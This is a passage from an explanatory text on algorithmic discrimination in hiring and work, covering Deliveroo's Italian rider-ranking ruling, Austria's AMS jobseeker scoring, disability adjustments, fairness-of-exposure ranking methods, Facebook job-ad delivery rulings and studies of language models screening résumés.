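The period over which output is measured matters as well as the unit. Suppose a third worker makes 12 units an hour full-time but takes five months of parental leave. If the employer divides her yearly output by a full year's hours, she appears to make 7 an hour, fewer than A. A model trained on yearly totals will then treat anything that predicts leave as a sign of low productivity. Dividing her output by the hours she worked avoids this.

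Monitoring software gives employers much more data, but they still have to decide whether to measure output per paid hour or per hour of actual work. Suppose two warehouse workers have eight-hour shifts and scan every item they pick. One picks 105 items an hour. The other picks 110 but takes an extra 40 minutes of breaks because of a medical condition. The second worker is faster per hour of picking but slower per paid hour, at about 101 items. If the software measures items per paid hour and also deducts points for idle time, it counts the breaks twice, because they have already lowered the hourly figure.

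Office software that counts keystrokes will record few for a person who dictates letters because typing hurts, however many letters they finish. The software measures the usual way of writing a letter, so if an employer uses its figures as the target variable for a screening system, the system will learn to favor applicants who type.

### Deliveroo's ranking of its riders

Until November 2020, the food-delivery company Deliveroo ranked its riders in Italy partly by how reliably they turned up. Three trade unions in Bologna took the company to court, and on 31 December 2020 the judge, Chiara Zompì, ruled that the system was discriminatory. *Behind the scenes of Deliveroo's algorithm* (Purificato, 2021) reports that most legal scholars welcomed the decision, especially because it had no precedent in Europe.

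Riders booked sessions for the following week on Mondays, and those with better scores could book earlier. The table lists the times when booking opened, taken from the judge's order, Tribunale di Bologna's *Ordinanza* (2021), and the hours that one rider, Antonio Prisco, said he could usually get at each time.

| Booking opened at | Riders admitted | Hours Prisco could book |
|---|---|---|
| 11 a.m. | The top 15% | Up to about 40 |
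| 3 p.m. | The next 25% | 13 to 17 |
| 5 p.m. | Everyone else | One or two, sometimes none |

Two scores determined a rider's place. The reliability score fell when a rider booked a session and didn't log in within its first 15 minutes. The app checked riders' locations and let them log in only from inside the delivery zone. The participation score counted how often a rider was available between 8 and 10 p.m. from Friday to Sunday, when most people order food.

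Canceling a session less than 24 hours ahead could also lower a rider's scores. Deliveroo denied this, but its website warned riders about it. Prisco testified that late cancellations had cut his reliability from 86% to 81% and moved him from the second group to the third. Deliveroo never explained to the court exactly how it calculated the scores.

Under Italian law, a neutral rule can be indirect discrimination if it puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. The unions' main concern was strikes. A rider who went on strike either missed a booked session and lost points, or canceled early and gave Deliveroo time to find a replacement, which defeated the purpose of striking. The judge treated union activity as a form of belief, which the law protects. She then applied the same reasoning to riders who missed sessions because they were ill, disabled or caring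 for a child.

Deliveroo said that its system did not record why a rider was absent and was not meant to. The judge found that this disregard for the reason was what made the system discriminatory. A rider who stayed home with a fever lost the same points as one who stayed home on a whim, although their situations were different.

Deliveroo's only witness, Martino Madelli, then said that the company did consider reasons in two cases. If an accident kept a rider from working consecutive shifts, or if the site crashed, staff could use a program that simulated the missed attendance. The judge concluded that Deliveroo could correct the scores and had deliberately chosen not to when riders missed shifts for any other reason.

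A similar correction would work for illness. Suppose a rider books 20 sessions, attends 17 and is ill for the other three. Counting every session gives a reliability of 85%, while excluding the three sessions missed through illness gives 100%. The scoring system requires only a record that the absences were excused, not the rider's diagnosis.

Deliveroo could still have won by showing that its rule pursued a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. It mainly argued that riders were self-employed, which the judge found too abstract. She objected that no reason could excuse a late cancellation under the rule, though she accepted rewarding riders who cancelled early. Deliveroo also argued that riders could log in without booking. She replied that this did not make the booking system lawful, and that bookings could fill most of the sessions anyway.

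Deliveroo had dropped the ranking by then, so the judge had no system to change. She ordered the company to publish the decision on its website and an extract in a national newspaper, and to pay the unions €50,000. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Italian court rules against 'discriminatory' rider-ranking algorithm* includes Deliveroo's response that the judgment concerned an old, optional booking model that the company did not use in any market.

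The ruling gives less guidance on the participation score. A parent who puts children to bed at weekends would score badly on it even if they never missed a session. The unions challenged both scores, but the judge mainly discussed how a strike or a late cancellation could lower the participation score.

### The Austrian employment service's score for jobseekers

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, built a system that scored unemployed people on their chances of finding work. Allhutter and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, reconstructed it from official documents and the developers' papers. The system used logistic regression to make two predictions and was meant to give advisers one of three recommendations.

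| Group | Prediction | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| A | More than a 66% chance of at least 90 days' work in the next seven months | Less, because these people would probably find work anyway |
| B | Everyone else | The most, including expensive training |
| C | Less than a 25% chance of at least 180 days' work in the next two years | Less, and supervision by an outside organization |

The method came from a research company. *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018), the company's documentation of the method, set off a public argument. Its example model gave women a weight of −0.14. The model also counted care duties against women but not against men, so a father looking after his children alone would have scored as if he had no care duties.

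The weight of −0.14 for women multiplies their odds of finding work by about 0.87, which can help a woman with good prospects and harm one with poor prospects. In the short-term model, a man with a 68% chance would be in group A, while a woman with an otherwise identical record would have a 65% chance and be in group B, where she would get more support. If the long-term model contained the same weight, a man with a 26% chance would stay in group B, while the equivalent woman would have a 23% chance, drop into group C and lose support.

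The AMS replied that the system showed the "harsh reality" of the labor market. Its president said the system counted care duties only for women because the data showed little effect on men's chances. The first point has some force, since an agency that ignored discrimination by employers might overestimate a woman's chances and withhold help she needs.

But the model recorded employers' behavior as a low score for the jobseeker. According to Allhutter and colleagues, the AMS was legally allowed to collect data on how employers recruit but did not use such data in the system. Even an accurate forecast doesn't determine who should get help. The AMS could have used the same scores to give the most support to the people with the worst chances.

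It chose group B because, in its experience, expensive programs did little for groups A and C. But the model did not estimate how much training improves a person's chances. Suppose a course would raise one woman's chance of work from 20% to 35% and another's from 50% to 55%. The first woman gains three times as much, but the system would recommend the course for the second.

Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, were the first to test the model on real people, a group of 678 jobseekers under 25 who had registered in Vienna in 2014. They rebuilt the young-adult version from its published weights and tested it on the 30% of the group they had set aside. It misclassified about a third of them. Of the people it predicted would find work quickly, half did, compared with 73% in the developers' documentation.

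In this version, being a woman added 0.20 to the score, while care duties subtracted 1.05 and a health impairment 0.82. The share of young women who found work was 9 percentage points higher than the share of young men, but the model predicted a gap of 19 points. It was therefore more likely to put a woman who needed help into group A by mistake. Critics of the −0.14 weight had expected the opposite error. However, the test group was small and caseworkers had already been supporting some of its members, so the results may not hold for older jobseekers or for the full system.

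The legal dispute concerned data protection. Austria's data protection authority banned the system in August 2020, before advisers across the country would have had to start using it in January 2021 (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023). A federal court sided with the AMS in December 2020, and the authority appealed. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof, Austria's highest administrative court, sent the case back in 2023.

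On 1 September 2025 the federal court again ruled for the AMS. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) explains that the judges found the system did not make prohibited automated decisions, because advisers kept full power to override the score. Eurofound adds that the ruling supports continued use of the tool, but VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the AMS had to delete the system in 2020, losing almost all of its investment of about €2.5 million, and will not revive it. The court ruled on data protection and did not decide whether the weights for women and care duties were fair.

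### Disability and adjustments

An adjustment, called an accommodation in the United States, is a change that lets a disabled person apply or work on equal terms, such as screen-reading software or extra time. An employer's records rarely show what a disabled person could do with an adjustment. *Definition drives design* (Newman-Griffis, Rauchberg and colleagues, 2022) shows how the designer's idea of disability shapes an AI system. Under the medical model, designers look for a person's conditions and impairments. Under the social model, they also look for barriers in the person's surroundings. The paper's examples come from health care and benefits, but an employer that attributes low output entirely to the worker is also following the medical model, perhaps without realizing it.

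In 2024 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) complained to the US Federal Trade Commission, on behalf of an autistic, biracial applicant, about personality tests that Aon sells for use in hiring. Kornilov (2025), in *When Algorithms Learn to Discriminate*, quotes the ACLU's allegation that the tests assess general traits, such as liveliness and positivity, that are "not clearly job related" and can screen out disabled people. Kornilov argues that statements such as "I prefer working alone" resemble the criteria for diagnosing autism. An autistic applicant who answers honestly could then get a low score without mentioning a diagnosis.

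These are allegations, and Kornilov gives no comparison of autistic and other applicants' scores. A test maker could reply that some of these traits matter in some jobs, as liveliness might for a children's entertainer. Settling the question would require comparing the scores with people's later work in a particular job. A trait that helps an entertainer may be irrelevant to an archivist, even if all the archive's present staff have it.

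A timed test can misjudge applicants even if it tests the right skill. Suppose a test for checking contracts has 40 questions, a limit of 20 minutes and a pass mark of 28. One applicant, Leila, listens to the questions through a screen reader and needs 45 seconds for each, so she answers 26 and gets 25 right. Another applicant answers all 40 and gets 29 right. Only he passes, although he made 11 mistakes and she made one. With 30 minutes and the same accuracy, she would have scored about 38.

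The employer might defend the test with a study showing that high scorers do better work. If nobody in the study used an adjustment, it estimates $E[P_0\mid S_0]$, the average performance of people with a given score when they take the test and do the job without an adjustment. For Leila, the employer needs $E[P_1\mid S_1]$, the same average when people have an adjustment for both. The two can be very different, because her score without an adjustment depends heavily on how long it takes to listen to a question, which hardly matters at work if she has a day for each contract.

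The adjusted score can also mislead. If the job involves checking 40 short contracts in 20 minutes, extra time in the test would hide a real difficulty. The employer should then find out whether better software or differently formatted contracts would let her meet the deadline.

Employers are unlikely to be able to answer this from past records, because they typically have little data on disabled employees and what they have is often incomplete (Sheard, 2025, *Algorithm-facilitated discrimination*). Sheard interviewed recruiters, career consultants and AI experts in Australia, and identified failure to provide adjustments as one of six ways in which employers' use of AI hiring systems creates a risk of discrimination. The interviews can't show how often this happens, but they suggest that before using a test, employers should check how applicants can request an adjustment, since a rejected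 applicant may never reach a person who could arrange one.

Gaps in employment cause a similar confusion, because a gap shows that somebody was not in a job, but not why, or how well they work. The person may have had an illness that has since been treated, or spent years caring for a parent who has died. The AMS said that a jobseeker's past employment had the strongest influence on its score, and it used separate models for people with incomplete records. That may make sense for predicting whether employers will hire someone. But an employer that uses gaps to judge merit is copying other employers' reluctance to hire, when it could test whether the applicant's skills are up to date.

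### When a job needs speed or fixed hours

Some jobs need speed or fixed hours. An emergency dispatcher has to answer within seconds, and a teacher has to be in the classroom when the children are. Deliveroo needs riders on Friday evenings because many people order food then. If employers had to ignore these needs, customers and colleagues would suffer, including colleagues with care duties of their own.

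A business may need something done without needing every worker to do it. Suppose a shop has 12 employees and needs three of them on Saturday evenings. If everyone takes turns, each works one Saturday in four. If two people can't work Saturdays, the other ten each work three Saturdays in ten, which is a small burden that the shop could offset with extra pay. If the shop had only four employees, excusing one would leave the other three working every Saturday. Saturday availability would then be much closer to essential, even though the job is the same.

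A job often requires a minimum speed, beyond which working faster adds little. If a dispatcher has to enter an address within ten seconds, an applicant who takes eight may be as useful as one who takes five. The employer should test speed as pass or fail. If it awards points for every second saved, speed can outweigh judgment, and applicants who type in an unusual way lose points for a difference that callers would never notice.

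### Separating a requirement from a habit

An employer can start by writing down the result it needs without mentioning how people usually achieve it. The table applies this to the kinds of rules discussed above.

| Rule based on habit | Result the work may need | Narrower rule |
|---|---|---|
| Never miss a booked session | Enough riders at busy times | Count only absences without an accepted reason |
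| Be available every evening | Somebody on duty each evening | Work an agreed share of evenings |
| Work 40 hours a week | A certain output, at a reasonable cost | Compare cost per unit, including fixed costs |
| Have no gaps in employment | Current skills | Pass a test of those skills |
| Finish the test in 20 minutes | Accurate work by the job's real deadline | Allow adjustments and use that deadline |

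The employer should then look for exceptions it already makes. If managers leave early for their own appointments, or the work continues when somebody is on vacation, constant availability is probably a habit. Deliveroo's two exceptions were revealing for this reason. But an exception doesn't prove that everyone could be excused at once, so the employer also has to work out how many people could be absent before the service suffered.

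If it is still unclear whether the job needs a requirement, the employer can change the arrangement for a few months and measure the result. In Kasy's example, Lakisha lost a promotion over evening availability. An employer could test that requirement by letting some staff hand over their late calls and checking whether customers wait longer. It should include the cost of the handover and ask the colleagues who take the calls. If the work suffers and no affordable arrangement fixes it, the employer has good evidence that the job needs evening availability, which would also help if it later had to prove business necessity in court. If the work doesn't suffer, the employer should remove evening availability from the target before training a model, because records of past promotions and reviews will still reflect a preference for it.

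## Ranking candidates and dividing attention among them

An employer that has removed such habits from its target can still exclude people by how it presents the scores. A recruiter with a list of 200 names rarely reads to the end, so a candidate's chances depend on their place in the list as well as their score. Researchers use the term "exposure" for the attention a candidate gets because of their place in the list.

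### How a gap of 0.03 becomes a gap of 45%

In *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, Singh and Joachims (2018) imagine a website that shows employers six applicants for a software job. Each applicant has a relevance score, and a score of 0.77 means that 77% of the employers who run this search would find the applicant relevant. Like most sites, this one sorts by score so that the most relevant applicants appear where the most employers will look. To estimate attention, Singh and Joachims use a standard curve from search-engine research, which gives the applicant in place $j$ an exposure of $1/\log_2(1+j)$.

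| Place | Applicant | Score | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Man | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 3 | Man | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Woman | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| 5 | Woman | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 6 | Woman | 0.75 | 0.36 |

The men's average exposure is 0.71 and the women's is 0.39, so the women get 45% less attention, although their average score is only 0.03 lower. (The paper puts the loss at 30%, but its own formula gives 45%.) Singh and Joachims note in a footnote that the 0.03 gap might exist only because 3% of employers are biased against women. In that case, sorting causes the bias of those few employers to greatly reduce the attention women get from all employers.

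The attention curve is a convention, and real attention also depends on the page. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) cites evidence that items which stand out visually draw more attention than their rank predicts. A site can measure its own curve by experiment. A steeper curve means that a small difference in score can produce a larger difference in attention.

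### Exposure in proportion to merit

Singh and Joachims propose that groups should get exposure in proportion to their merit. For two groups $A$ and $B$, the rule is

$$\frac{\text{mean exposure of }A}{\text{mean merit of }A}=\frac{\text{mean exposure of }B}{\text{mean merit of }B}.$$

The women's average merit is 0.76 and the men's 0.79, so the women should get 96% as much exposure as the men. A single fixed order will rarely produce exactly that ratio, but a site can show different orders to different employers. If 53% of employers see the men first and 47% see the women first, the men's average exposure is 0.56 and the women's is 0.54. A common measure of how useful a list is to employers multiplies each applicant's score by their exposure and adds up the results. With this mixture of orders, the total is only about 0.5% lower than when every employer sees the applicants sorted by score.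 Singh and Joachims also provide a method for finding the mixture that lowers the total least.

Singh and Joachims compare this with a rule that gives both groups equal exposure whatever their merit. If the women's scores were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, equal exposure would still give the women half of the employers' attention, and most of it would be wasted. The proportional rule can't always be satisfied. Putting all three men first gives them about 1.8 times the women's exposure, so if the men's average merit were more than 1.8 times the women's, no order of these six people would satisfy the rule. The rule also doesn't control how exposure is divided within a group. Under the mixture above, the man who scored 0.78 still gets 41% less exposure than the man who scored 0.80. Singh and Joachims suggest that a site could treat each person as a group of one.

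The rule can be only as fair as the estimates of merit it uses. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey of the field, describes a related method by the same researchers as giving candidates only the exposure they "deserve" for their relevance. If the women in the example were as good as the men, at 0.79, but biased ratings put their average at 0.60, the rule would give them 24% less exposure. An auditor who used the same ratings would find that the site had followed the rule. Still, the loss of exposure under the proportional rule is roughly as large as the error in the ratings, whereas sorting can turn a tiny error into a 45% loss.

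### When nobody knows who is better

Both approaches treat a score as if it were the person's merit. Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021) argue in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* that grades, tests and references are only evidence of merit, and that a fair ranking should reflect how strong that evidence is. They replace each score with a probability distribution, which lists the merits a person might have and how likely each one is. They say that if applicant A has a 60% chance of being better than applicant B, A should rank above B 60% of the time rather than always.

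For longer lists, they call a ranking method $\phi$-fair if, for every person $x$ and every place $k$,

$$P(x\text{ is placed in the top }k)\ \ge\ \phi\cdot P(x\text{ is truly among the best }k).$$

The number $\phi$ runs from 0, which allows any ranking, to 1, which is complete fairness in this sense. If two applicants have grade averages of 3.9 and 3.8, and the second has a 40% chance of being the better worker, then the second must rank first 40% of the time at $\phi=1$ and at least 20% of the time at $\phi=0.5$. A technique called Thompson sampling achieves complete fairness by drawing a merit value for each person at random from their distribution and sorting people by those values. As the evidence improves, the ranking gets closer to ordinary sorting.

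The researchers first tested how much fairness reduces a list's usefulness by ranking films using a public set of viewers' ratings. Complete fairness lowered the usual measure of usefulness by less than one percentage point, and by at most 2% under the most extreme settings they tried. They note that companies would consider 2% substantial.

The researchers then built a system that recommended papers to attendees of a 2020 computer science conference. It randomly assigned users to either ordinary sorting or the fair method. The fair method roughly halved the number of papers in the lowest tier of exposure. The table shows what the average user did.

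| Activity per user | Sorted by score (213 users) | Fair method (248 users) |
|---|---|---|
| Pages of recommendations viewed | 10.81 | 10.80 |
| Abstracts read | 3.72 | 2.68 |
| Papers added to calendar | 1.44 | 0.85 |
| PDFs read | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Bookmarks added | 0.32 | 0.61 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that fairness did not seem to harm users much. But users of the fair method read 28% fewer abstracts, and the trial was too small to show whether that was chance. Films and papers also differ from job applicants because a site can show them thousands of times, so the luck evens out. If a company fills one job by lottery, two equal candidates have the same chance, but one of them still doesn't get the job and can't easily check that the lottery was honest. Singh and colleagues reply that choosing a candidate with a grade average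 of 3.91 over one with 3.90 is also close to a lottery, though it is easier to defend.

In one of Singh and colleagues' own examples, fairness lowers the quality of recommendations much more. A job site has to recommend one person. It has an excellent candidate from the majority group. It also has, say, ten minority candidates, one of whom is slightly better still while the other nine are useless, but it can't tell which is which. A fully fair site has to pick among the ten at random, so it recommends a useless candidate nine times out of ten. The researchers see a benefit in this, because it gives the site a strong reason to learn more about minority candidates. An employer might prefer that the site learn more about them before the employer accepts the rule.

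The researchers acknowledge that biased evidence would bias this method too, but they argue that people should at least state their assumptions in the distribution. An admissions officer who thinks that private tutoring inflates rich applicants' test scores could write down what such a score implies about merit, and others could then challenge the estimate.

### Groups the model knows less about

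Uncertainty does the most harm when it is greater for one group than for another. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (Rastogi and Joachims, 2023) gives the example of a college with 500 places and 12,000 applicants. The college's model has plenty of information about the 10,000 majority applicants, and gives 1,000 of them a 90% chance of being qualified and the rest a 1% chance. It has little information about the 2,000 minority applicants and gives each of them a 10% chance. All these estimates are correct on average, so about 200 minority applicants are qualified. If staff read applications in order of score, they will fill the class before they reach any minority applicants.

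Rastogi and Joachims propose that, at every point in the list, the college should have reached the same share of each group's qualified applicants. They found that exposure rules and Thompson sampling do not usually achieve this. To fill 500 places under their proposal, the college would admit about 416 majority and 84 minority applicants. Staff would have to read about 1,300 applications instead of 556, because they would read ten minority applications for each qualified person they found. The proposal therefore shifts part of the burden of the model's uncertainty from the applicants to the college. It also assumes that staff judge every application correctly.

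Improving a ranking's accuracy can leave unemployed people with fewer job offers. *Optimal Selection Using Algorithmic Rankings with Side Information* (Donahue, Immorlica and Lucier, 2025) models an employer that sees a ranking of candidates and knows which ones already have jobs. An employer that prefers unemployed candidates because they are more likely to accept an offer will look some way down an unreliable ranking to find one. If the ranking becomes more accurate, the employer has less reason to pass over the top candidate, even if that person has a job. This result is theoretical, and the paper does not estimate how often it happens.

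### Ranking by clicks, replies or cost

Job sites and advertising platforms rarely learn how well anyone does a job. They record clicks, replies and costs, and usually rank by those.

Replies depend partly on the ranking itself. Two equally good candidates might each get a message from 20% of the recruiters who look at their profile. On the curve above, the one in first place hears from 20% of recruiters and the one in sixth place from about 7%, because fewer recruiters look that far. A platform that treats replies as merit will conclude that the first candidate is nearly three times as good and keep the order. Dividing replies by exposure can correct this mistake but not recruiters' prejudices, because a recruiter who sees a profile and ignores it because of a foreign name looks the same in the data as one who found the candidate unsuitable.

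An ad system that minimizes cost can favor one group even when another is more interested in the ad. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker ran an ad for careers in science and technology in 191 countries, intending it to reach men and women equally, but over 20% more men than women saw it. According to *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019), women were more likely than men to click on the ad, and Lambrecht and Tucker suspected that women were more expensive to reach because other advertisers wanted them too. As a hypothetical example, if showing the ad costs 3 cents for a woman and 2 cents for a man, and 1.3% of women and 1% of men click, a click costs $2.31 from a woman and $2.00 from a man, so a system told to buy the cheapest clicks will show the ad to men.

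Ali and colleagues ran identical ads on Facebook with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55% of the audience at the lowest budgets and under 45% at the highest. An employer with a small budget could therefore reach proportionally fewer women without choosing to.

They also found that Facebook predicted who would be interested before anyone had reacted. They took pictures that would stereotypically appeal to men or to women and made them 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. Among all US users, the audience was 58% male for the "masculine" squares and 44% male for the "feminine" ones. The most likely explanation is that software had classified the hidden pictures.

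For the main test, the researchers advertised 11 kinds of job, with five pictures for each. They ran all the ads at the same time for 24 hours, with the same budget and target audience, and asked Facebook to maximize clicks. The audience for the lumber ads was over 90% male and over 70% white, while the audience for the janitor ads was over 65% female and over 75% Black. Women made up 85% of the audience for the supermarket cashier ads, and Black users made up 75% of the audience for the taxi driver ads. Because all the ads faced the same competition from other advertisers, prices alone cannot explain these differences. The researchers caution that they measured only their own ads, and the experiment does not show how many people missed a job as a result.

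Most people who never see an ad for lumberjacks probably lose nothing, but the few who would have applied can't find out what they missed. Ali and colleagues contrast this with a newspaper, where anyone who buys a copy can see the job ads aimed at other people.

### Rulings on Facebook's job ads

In the United States, Facebook responded to lawsuits by no longer letting advertisers target job, housing and credit ads by age, gender or postal code, and it later did the same in Canada and the European Union. This does not address the problem Ali and colleagues found, since their ads had no such targeting. It may even make the problem worse, because a broader audience gives the platform more choice about who sees an ad.

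European equality bodies have since ruled on the platform's role in this. On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated by gender in how it showed job ads to Dutch Facebook users, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. The evidence came from the campaign group Global Witness, which tested job ads in six countries. KVIA, a US television station, reports that Facebook showed ads for mechanics mostly to men and those for preschool teachers mostly to women. Global Witness had an interest in the outcome, but its results resemble those of Ali and colleagues.

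Dotto (2025), in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, reports the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights' view that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm. Prakken d'Oliveira, the complainants' law firm, explains in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination* that the tests created a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to refute, and that Meta had a duty to look for stereotyping and counteract it. This makes the company that sets the objective responsible for a skewed audience, even if no advertiser asked for one.

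Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the Dutch women's rights group that brought the case, said in October 2026 that the tests had also shown differences by age, but that the institute did not find age discrimination (Anadolu Ajansı, *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*). Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des Droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025 (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025). It gave Meta three months to say how it would make job ads non-discriminatory. Meta said it disagreed and was considering its options, according to NDTV's article of the same title.

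### Balancing a recruiter's list

LinkedIn changed the order of the candidates that recruiters see, using a method its researchers Geyik and colleagues described in 2019. For each search, the software calculates what share of the matching candidates are women, then orders the list so that women make up roughly that share however far down a recruiter reads. If 40% of matching candidates are women, a recruiter who reads only the first ten names should see about four women.

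This rule would alternate men and women among the six software applicants. If a man is first, the women's average exposure rises from 0.39 to 0.47, while the men's falls from 0.71 to 0.63. The women still get 25% less exposure than the men, so a list can divide attention unequally even when it has the right proportions.

LinkedIn tested the method by giving some recruiters the new order and others the old one. The number of searches with representative results nearly tripled, and the company found no significant change in how many messages recruiters sent or candidates accepted. This is good evidence that balanced results need not make a search tool less useful to recruiters, but it does not show whether more women got jobs. The method also takes the pool of matching candidates as given, so if a recruiter searches for ten years of unbroken employment, the results keep the imbalance that requirement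 creates.

Designers also have to decide which groups to balance, and the people being ranked may have different concerns from theirs. *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (Kaya and Bogers, 2025) studies a Danish recruitment agency whose software suggests candidates from a database of over 160,000 CVs. Recruiters use the suggestions to decide whom to encourage to apply. Kaya and Bogers interviewed ten recruiters, 16 other agency employees, nine job seekers and five client companies, and asked each what fairness in hiring meant before offering their own definition. They wanted to match people's experiences with ways of measuring fairness, and doubted that any single measure would suit everyone. For example, a recruiter might consider a list fair if everyone on it can do the job, while a job seeker might be concerned about the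 people who never appear on it.

Kaya and Bogers also surveyed 246 job seekers. About 30% said they had experienced discrimination or unfair treatment while looking for work, and 20% did not know. Among those who said they had, age was the most commonly suspected reason, followed by gender. The survey does not measure how common discrimination is, because it records the suspicions of people who chose to answer. But it gives the agency a reason to check its lists for age as well as gender, since software could put equal numbers of men and women in the top ten and still leave out everyone over 55.

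## Asking a language model for the best candidate

Job sites and recruitment agencies rank people using systems built to predict a particular score. A recruiter can instead give a chatbot a job advert and a pile of résumés and ask who is best, without building such a system. The recruiter can read the prompt and the advert, but has to test the model to find out what its training adds to them.

### Weights that nobody chose

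*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) describes such an experiment at Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers. The researchers wrote 16 briefs for a software project and 10,800 invented profiles, covering every combination of details such as skills, experience, daily rate and first name. For each pairing of brief and profile, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a score out of 10 for how likely the client was to hire that person. Because the details varied independently, the researchers could measure how much each one changed the score.

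| Difference from a strong, well-matched profile | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Less experience than the brief requires | −2.25 |
| No projects, ratings or badge on the platform | −1.20 |
| Very different technical skills | −0.70 |
| Wants remote work when the brief requires on-site work | −0.50 |
| Daily rate above or below the client's target | −0.3 to −0.6 |
| Female or Arabic first name | Under 0.01, not significant |

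Adding up such weights reproduced 90% of the variation in the scores. The briefs specified skills, experience, working arrangements and pay. They did not require a record on the platform, but a newcomer to it lost more points than someone with the wrong skills. The model also gave lower scores to people who charged less than the client offered. One of its explanations was that a low rate "may indicate limited experience", although every profile stated the person's experience. A freelancer who charges less because they urgently need work would lose points for it.

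The prompt may have caused some of this, because the model had to estimate how likely the client was to hire each person. Real clients rely on reputation, so the model may have been predicting their habits rather than assessing who would do the work best. The study also covers only one model, which Google has since replaced.

### Does the model pick the better-qualified person?

*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses 186 real job adverts to test whether a model follows the advert. The researchers used language models to list each advert's required and preferred qualifications and to write a résumé with all the required ones and none of the preferred ones. They made weaker versions by removing one to three required qualifications, and stronger versions by adding one to three preferred ones. To make equally qualified pairs, they reworded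 the original résumé and added names, awards or memberships that suggested the candidate was a Black or white man or woman.

The model being tested could choose either candidate or decline to choose. Let $P(a,b)$ be its answer for candidates $a$ and $b$, with $\bot$ for declining. If $S$ is the set of unequal pairs, with $c^+$ the better candidate and $c^-$ the weaker one, then

$$\text{criterion validity}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(c^+,c^-)\in S}\mathbb{1}\left[P(c^+,c^-)=c^+\right].$$

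The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ counts 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so this is the share of unequal pairs in which the model picks the better candidate. If $E$ is the set of equal pairs, then

$$\text{discriminant validity}=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(c_A,c_B)\in E}\mathbb{1}\left[P(c_A,c_B)=\bot\right],$$

which is the share of equal pairs in which the model declines to choose. The table shows results for seven of the nine models. Where it gives a range, the two figures are for résumés written by Claude and by Gemini.

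| Model | Picks the better candidate, one qualification apart | Picks the better candidate, three apart | Declines to choose between equals (software engineering) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 99% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% | 90% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |
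| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |

An employer needs both measures. Llama 3.3 70B looks excellent on equal pairs only because it so often declines to choose, even when one candidate is clearly better. For every model except Llama 3.1 8B, at least 84% of the errors on unequal pairs were failures to choose rather than choices of the weaker candidate. A failure to choose does little harm if a recruiter then reads both résumés.

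The models did somewhat worse on real résumés that people had posted on Reddit. For software jobs, GPT-5's criterion validity fell from 94% to 87% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 97% to 92%. When the models had to choose between equally qualified candidates, most picked white men least often, though GPT-5 picked each group at nearly the same rate.

The test uses the advert's list as the definition of merit, so it cannot show that the list itself excludes people. If Strategeion's advert had named team sport as a preferred qualification, a model would get a perfect score for always choosing an applicant who played team sport over Hara, even if the two were otherwise identical.

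The test also leaves out most of the comparisons a recruiter has to make. It has a right answer only when one candidate has everything the other has, or when both have the same qualifications. Suppose an advert lists ten qualifications and each applicant has an even chance of having each one. Applicant A's qualifications are all among B's unless A has one that B lacks, which happens with probability ¼ for each item. The chance that either applicant's list contains the other's is therefore

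$$2\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^{10}-\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10}\approx 0.11.$$

In the other 89% of pairs, each applicant has something the other lacks, so the model has to weigh one qualification against another, as in Phillips-Brown's example of the two basketball players. A model could pass this test and still use weights that the employer would reject.

### How racial and gender bias changed direction

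In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested fourteen models released between 2023 and 2026 for racial bias, and thirteen of them for gender bias. They used about 6,000 real US job postings and created 24,024 pairs of applicants who were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each model gave a yes or no answer on whether an applicant should get a phone interview. The prompt gave the company, job title, location and date but no duties or requirements, which left the definition of a good applicant to the model.

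OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, returned a yes for white applicants 2.12 percentage points more often than for Black applicants. Kline, Rose and Walters had found almost the same gap, 2.1 points, in a field experiment in which they sent more than 83,000 applications to large US employers. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, favored Black applicants by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, showed no significant gap. None of the thirteen models from 2024 or later significantly favored white applicants. Nine significantly favored Black applicants, although two of those nine results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

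Gender followed a similar pattern. GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models favored women. Claude 3 Haiku favored women the most, by 5.8 points.

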